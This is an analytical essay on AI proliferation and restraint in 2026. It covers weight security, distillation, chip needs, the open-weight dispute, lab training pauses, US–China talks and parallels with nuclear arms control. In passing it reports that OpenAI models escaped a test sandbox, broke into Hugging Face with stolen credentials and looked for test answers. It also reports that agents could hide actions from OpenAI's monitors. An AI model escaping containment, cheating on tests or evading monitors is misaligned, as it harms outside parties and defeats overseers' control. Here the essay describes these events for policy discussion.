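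Weights are easier to control than insights because they are bulky. A developer can keep them on a few isolated machines and limit how fast data leaves. If those machines could send out only one megabit a second, the one-terabyte copy would take about three months instead of 2.2 hours, giving the developer that long to notice.

Laboratories say little about how well they protect their weights. Anthropic announced stronger protection against theft, including limits on outgoing data, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. But in its policy, it did not promise to stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted it. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework used RAND's scale to set targets, which do not show what a company has achieved. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a specialist guesses that most leading laboratories are between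 levels 2 and 3, with a few starting on level 4, and notes that none has said so publicly.

If that guess is roughly right, a determined state could probably steal a leading model. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a task force is developing a level 5 standard that companies could adopt, while laboratories' own security teams try to avoid slowing development. Security and speed are harder to reconcile at the highest levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting insights at those levels will require isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel, some of which companies may be unable to arrange without state help.

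### Distillation

A competitor can copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains another model to reproduce the answers. DeepSeek used this method on its own models in January 2025, training six smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. One of them, with 32 billion weights, reasoned better than a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained directly by trial and error.

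Collecting 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each would require 4 billion tokens, which would cost at most $20,000 to produce by RAND's 2024 estimate. But the imitator also needs a capable model to start from and chips to train it, so distillation shortens the work of a competent laboratory more than it helps a beginner.

How much Chinese laboratories have gained this way is disputed. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The accusation comes from a competitor, and the number of exchanges does not show how much the resulting models improved. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is much weaker at cyberattacks than the leading American models. That would make sense if American providers refuse the most dangerous requests, because the distilled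 model would then have no answers to those requests to train on.

Providers can close suspicious accounts and hide a model's intermediate reasoning, but they can't stop distillation entirely while they sell access to the public, because an imitator's questions can look much like a customer's. Level 5 security would therefore protect the weights file but wouldn't stop imitators from copying some of the model's capability by querying it.

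### Chips for one copy and for thousands

Whoever has the weights still needs chips to run them. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them holds 1,128 gigabytes, enough for a one-terabyte model and a little working space. Moonshot's instructions for Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion weights, recommended 16 H200s for long texts. The table below assumes eight chips, the $300,000 that an H200 server cost in China in late 2025, and power use of about one kilowatt per chip.

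| Copies running | H200 chips | Cost of servers | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | $300,000 | 8 kilowatts |
| 100 | 800 | $30 million | 0.8 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | $300 million | 8 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 80,000 | $3 billion | 80 megawatts |

A small company could afford to run one copy, but running 10,000 would need a data centre visible to satellites. The proposed treaty would let anyone keep 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Those chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them, enough for one copy. The American limit of about 750 rented chips would allow 93 copies.

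A large operation needs less hardware than one copy per agent would require, because one copy can work on many tasks at once. If each copy handled 50 tasks, a thousand AI agents working in parallel would need 20 servers with 160 chips. Chips are still a bottleneck for such an operation, but much less of one than the table suggests.

Some dangers require only one copy of a model, because a single user can ask it for help making a pathogen or use it to look for a way into a company's network. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3 used published Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks for about $1,000 each. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. At these prices, a shortage of chips will deter hardly anyone.

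Other dangers depend on scale, such as reading a whole population's messages or replacing thousands of researchers. A government using a model to read a billion messages a day, at 100 tokens each, would process 100 billion tokens a day, which could cost up to $500,000 at RAND's 2024 price. A state could afford that, but most criminal groups could not. Export controls on chips can still limit operations of this size after the weights have spread.

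Running a model of any given ability also takes less hardware over time. According to Epoch's August 2025 analysis, models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of leading models within a year. A capability that needs a $300,000 server today may soon need only a gaming computer.

### The dispute over open release

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarising an MIT Technology Review article). If only a few companies hold the best weights, they and their governments decide who may use them. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two of its models (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Anthropic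 could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both off for customers worldwide. Nobody could have switched off a model running on a customer's own server this way. Canada's 2026 AI strategy likewise presents open-source AI as an alternative to dependence on a few suppliers, according to Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026).

Researchers benefit from open models because they can examine and alter the weights, and AISI does some of its safety work this way. NDTV cites a study which found that 44% of this year's research papers that relied on a single family of models used open ones. Open models also put pressure on prices. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the European bank Revolut says it cut its coding costs by 90% by moving 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models.

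Defenders of computer systems use open models too. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face defended itself partly with the open model GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restrictions are currently a greater risk than the models themselves.

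Opponents reply that a closed provider can screen requests for signs of hacking or weapons work and ban the users responsible, whereas the developer of a downloaded model can do neither. Safety training offers little protection, because users can retrain a published model to stop refusing requests. In September 2026 Anthropic argued that the free availability of GLM-5.3 posed a major risk of cyberattacks. Henry Papadatos of the French non-profit SaferAI calls Delangue's argument overstated, because a criminal group can change tactics within a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

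Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models. Nvidia, which joined 24 other companies in July in signing an open letter against restrictions, sells the chips that open models run on. These interests are a reason to check each side's evidence, but they don't determine who is right.

Much of the disagreement over open release is about whether defenders can use a model as fast as attackers can. In computer security they sometimes can, since the same model that finds a flaw can help repair it. This seems less likely for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes far longer to test and distribute than a software update. A blanket rule for or against open release would therefore fit one of these dangers badly. A contributor to Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but opposes exempting them from requirements to reduce risk. The White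 House's voluntary review of advanced models reportedly covers only closed ones.

Supporters of openness can also argue that withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is already public. This is a good defence of later releases at a given level of ability, but not of the first. The first release is hard to prevent because only one developer has to publish. Suppose ten developers have equally capable models, and each independently has a 10% chance of releasing its weights. The probability that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The decision also rests partly with the Chinese government. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that in July Xi Jinping called for both open source and "security and controllability" in the same speech, and thinks China has not yet decided how to balance them.

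### Before and after publication

Until the weights leave the developer's machines, control depends on how well they are secured and on what the developer and governments decide. The developer can test the model, delay its release, sell access without sharing the weights, or never deploy it. A government can demand any of these, and in June 2026 a single government letter was enough to end every customer's access to two models.

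A nuclear programme takes years, which gives other governments time to apply political pressure. Once a model's weights are published, that time shrinks to the hours a download takes. A government can still order websites to remove the weights, prosecute people who misuse them, or press cloud companies not to run the model. These measures may reduce harm, but they cannot recover every copy, because nobody knows how many exist or where they are. When South Africa gave up its six bombs, inspectors could account for the uranium. If Z.ai regretted releasing GLM-5.3, it could delete its own copy but not the copies other people had downloaded.

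## Whether governments and companies want to restrain AI

A developer can keep its model weights private, a government can refuse to sell chips, and rival governments can agree to limit training, but only if they are willing to accept the losses. What they have already given up is better evidence of that willingness than what they say, since hardly anyone in politics or the industry opposes safe AI. The same was true of the states that could have built nuclear weapons.

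### Delays in 2026

| Date | Who imposed it | What it cost | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | US government | Several weeks' use of two Anthropic models | Export controls |
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of one kind of training, and a longer hold on its largest planned run | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic | Several weeks of its riskier training exercises | Security |
| September | OpenAI | 11 days of training its most capable models | A research model reached the internet |
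| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its permitted tasks |
| November | Anthropic | At least six weeks on its next model | Security and alignment |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety in August. The company resumed full training on 1 October after an 11-day pause over security concerns (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

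OpenAI's two training pauses add up to about 25 days, and Anthropic's lasted six weeks. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If the companies had made no progress in that time, OpenAI would have lost about a fifth of that lead and Anthropic about a third. Both lost less than this because other work continued. But OpenAI and Anthropic are much closer to each other than to their open-weight rivals, and a few weeks can decide which of them sells the best model.

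These were real sacrifices, but they look more like repairs than abstention, much as a chemical company shuts down a leaking plant, fixes it and restarts production. OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and it repaired the flaws they found. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, had separately discovered a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told both groups that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw* (2026).

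Promises to pause AI development have been a less reliable sign of political will than actual pauses. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Post and colleagues would count such a public pledge as a sign of political will, but Anthropic reversed it and its business kept growing. The delay it announced in November is stronger evidence, because the company gave up time when no law required it to.

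### Why companies wait for each other

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause", only the option of one (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

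Signing the letter required little of the signatories, so it is weak evidence that they would accept a slowdown. It is better evidence of why they have not already slowed down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view in the industry that development may soon have to slow, but that no company can risk slowing down alone.

The remedy depends on whether this is really a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of two companies gets 6 if both slow down, 4 if both race, and 1 if it slows down alone. If a company that races alone gets 8, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Proof that the rival has slowed down would not change this, but a fine of 4 for racing would. If a company that races alone gets only 5, perhaps because customers avoid a reckless company, each prefers to slow down as long as it knows the other is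 doing the same, so verification would be enough.

The signatories' request for tools fits the milder case, but Amodei has since asked the government to compel companies. On 30 November he proposed that Congress require risk assessments before training and let the government block unsafe models. He also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. He still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

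Commercial interest may explain some of this enthusiasm for rules, since a leading company can afford evaluators more easily than a small competitor can. But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Commercial interest does not explain that admission, which gives regulators and customers a reason to distrust his own company.

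### Washington

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, has no penalties. The companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) agreed to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the controls, hire outside evaluators and make an independent board committee responsible for the results. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no government auditor and no common testing method. It could reveal problems, but it does not limit the size of the models the companies may train or how fast they may train them.

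Trump has mostly spoken against slowing AI. In mid-September he said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). The same month, he called fears of an AI takeover a hoax (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*). After his party lost the midterm elections, he told CBS "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (The Indian Express, *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). He wrongly added that China had none. Since 2023, China has required many public AI services to register their algorithms and undergo a security assessment, though these rules deal largely with content.

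His government's actions are less hostile to restraint than his words. Besides the order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict who could use parts of it. Both companies lost sales as a result. But the government was denying capabilities to foreigners and possible attackers, and it let both companies continue training. It showed a will to withhold rather than to abstain, in the terms used for nuclear weapons. Its chip controls show the same will to withhold, although it has reversed them several times.

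Voters may push for more restraint. In one exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and voters passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres (Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)). Some of them were presumably worried about electricity bills rather than dangerous models. Polling cited in Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* is clearer evidence of concern about safety. It found that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if these slow development.

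Wiblin points out that the president can still veto any law. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives in January. Even if every Democrat agreed, the Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

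### The dialogue with China

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in September during talks on economic and trade issues that Xinhua, China's state news agency, called "candid, in-depth and constructive" (Zhang (2026), in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two sides also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected them to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

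Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times, a state-run Chinese newspaper, reported that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control" (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). It is unclear whether officials also held the formal session promised by November.

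None of this has required either government to give up much. Warning a rival of an accident is useful to both, and few generals want a machine to start a war. But agreements that demand little can come before ones that demand more. In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other of accidents involving nuclear weapons, and eight months later they capped their missile launchers. Negotiators had worked on both in the same talks, so the first agreement did not necessarily lead to the second.

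The United States also tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and two Chinese ministries objected. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Global Times that Washington now had to take concrete steps to undo the damage. The controls complicate any future agreement on compute, because China gains less by accepting limits on how it uses chips if it expects the United States to deny it chips whatever it does.

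### Would China cheat?

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) makes the most forceful case against an agreement. Dodge and Hochberg write for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that favours a strong nuclear deterrent. They argue that American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They also argue that China is behind and could catch up by secretly speeding up while others slowed down. Inspectors, in their view, could not tell what an AI system was for, since the same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email. They recommend that the United States and its allies deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud computing, and develop AI as fast as possible themselves.

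Their argument about courts rests on a real difference between the two countries, but it is not conclusive, because the United States can also leave agreements openly, as it did with Iran in 2018. Their objection about inspections applies more to a ban on military AI than to a limit on training compute. They also cite smuggled chips as evidence that nobody could enforce a treaty, yet they recommend export controls, which also fail when smugglers succeed.

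Dodge and Hochberg's main historical example is a failure of enforcement rather than detection. They acknowledge that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and lacked the will to stop it. An agreement with China would therefore need a penalty that the United States was prepared to impose, and they may be right that it would hesitate. But their claim that a treaty has "essentially zero" chance of limiting authoritarian states' most advanced work is too strong. The Soviet Union thought nuclear missiles essential and still accepted limits on them once satellites could be used to count the launchers.

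Those who think restraint is possible argue that both governments share an interest in avoiding accidents. Neither would benefit from AI that escaped its control, and Bessent has said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". This shared interest is a good reason to expect both sides to use a warning channel honestly, but a weaker reason to expect them to slow down, because a government can worry about accidents and still be more worried about falling behind.

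A simple calculation shows how the two fears compare. Let w be a government's chance of winning the race, q the chance that the winner's lead lasts, and L what a lasting lead gains the winner and costs the loser. Let c be the chance that racing leads to a loss of control, and C the resulting damage to each side. Compared with a verified slowdown that leaves neither ahead, racing is worth

q × L × (2w − 1) − c × C

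Suppose L is 100, C is 200 and q is one half. A government with a 60% chance of winning should race if it thinks the chance of disaster is below 5%. A government with a 40% chance of winning should prefer the slowdown even if it sees no risk of disaster. China's interest in limits therefore does not prove that it plans to cheat, since any country that is behind would want them. But a country that is behind would have good reason to cheat if it believed it would not be caught.

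The calculation also shows how agreement could fail without bad faith. If each government thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, both will race. A government that considers the danger a hoax sets c at zero and races whenever it expects to win. But if q falls to one tenth, a government with a 60% chance of winning should race only if the chance of disaster is below 1%. Evidence that leads in AI do not last would therefore make restraint more attractive to the country that is ahead. A real slowdown, though, might preserve the American lead, which would appeal to Washington but discourage Beijing from agreeing.

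### Civilian benefits and private developers

Under the central bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state could give up nuclear weapons and keep nuclear power. A limit on advanced AI cannot separate dangerous uses from beneficial ones as cleanly, because the same model can serve attackers and defenders. Abstaining would therefore mean giving up some medical research and business income, which makes restraint less attractive even to a government with no military ambitions.

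Private companies build the leading models, whereas governments ran or closely directed the early nuclear weapons programmes. A company can act before its government does, as OpenAI and Anthropic did this year. But it has investors and competitors, and it cannot promise what another company will do. President Nixon could end the American biological weapons programme with one decision, but no one at OpenAI can end AI development that way.

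Governments also understood what nuclear weapons do much better than they understand what AI might do. After Hiroshima, nobody doubted that a bomb could destroy a city, even if governments disagreed about who should have it. The feared harms from AI range from cyberattacks, which have already happened, to a permanent loss of human control, which many people find hard to believe. A voter who wants fewer data centres, an official worried about Chinese hackers and a researcher afraid of losing control can all support "guardrails" but oppose each other's bills.

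### India's test and the Hugging Face attack

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use both peacefully. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days, but the United States kept supplying fuel for an Indian power station for several years.

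The test did much more to change how exporters behaved. In 1975 seven countries, including the Soviet Union and France, began secret meetings in London to agree on common rules for nuclear sales. The group, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, had grown to fifteen by January 1978, when it published its guidelines. That year France stopped the sale of a plutonium separation plant to Pakistan under American pressure, but West Germany refused to cancel a large deal with Brazil. The suppliers did not meet again until 1991, when inspectors were uncovering Iraq's secret programme. They added controls on dual-use goods the next year. In 2008 they exempted India from their main condition for nuclear sales.

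India's test therefore helped make governments willing to withhold nuclear exports, but very little willing to punish India. Another committee of exporters had been working on a list of controlled goods since 1971, so the test was not the only cause. The shock gave governments a reason to hurry and to bring in France, which had stayed outside that committee.

The Hugging Face attack was a similar warning. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its models in an isolated system. The models escaped through a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and used stolen passwords or keys to break into Hugging Face, where they looked for the answers to the test. Hugging Face had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

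Reactions came faster than in 1974. The letter from AI company employees appeared about two weeks after the attack, and OpenAI's first pause followed in August. In early September the sponsors of the strongest state AI laws called such incidents "a warning shot to us all" (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). The White House Accord followed later that month. The attack probably strengthened existing industry fears, since Anthropic had warned in June that the world lacked the means to slow AI development deliberately.

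The White House Accord is weak because it mostly commits companies to check themselves, not because it is voluntary. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are not legally binding either, but they specified which sales exporters should refuse, and other governments could often notice if such a sale went ahead. The remedy was also clearer in 1974, when a few exporters could fix the problem by changing the terms of their sales. Better containment would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI could repair its systems and resume training without accepting any limit on what it built.

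An incident can also make a technology more attractive. India's test gave Pakistan a stronger reason to want a bomb, and an AI system that can break into a well-defended company is obviously valuable to an intelligence agency. In the cost model, such an incident raises both the political cost P and the benefit B. Bessent responded to cyberattacks using Chinese AI models by saying that American companies had to keep their lead.

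A recent spying scandal has affected Congress more directly than the July attack did. In late October The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive to be a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. Lau and colleagues report that the scandal increased support in both parties for stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill. Members had already proposed such controls, so the scandal seems to have sped up their efforts, much as India's test sped up the exporters' efforts.
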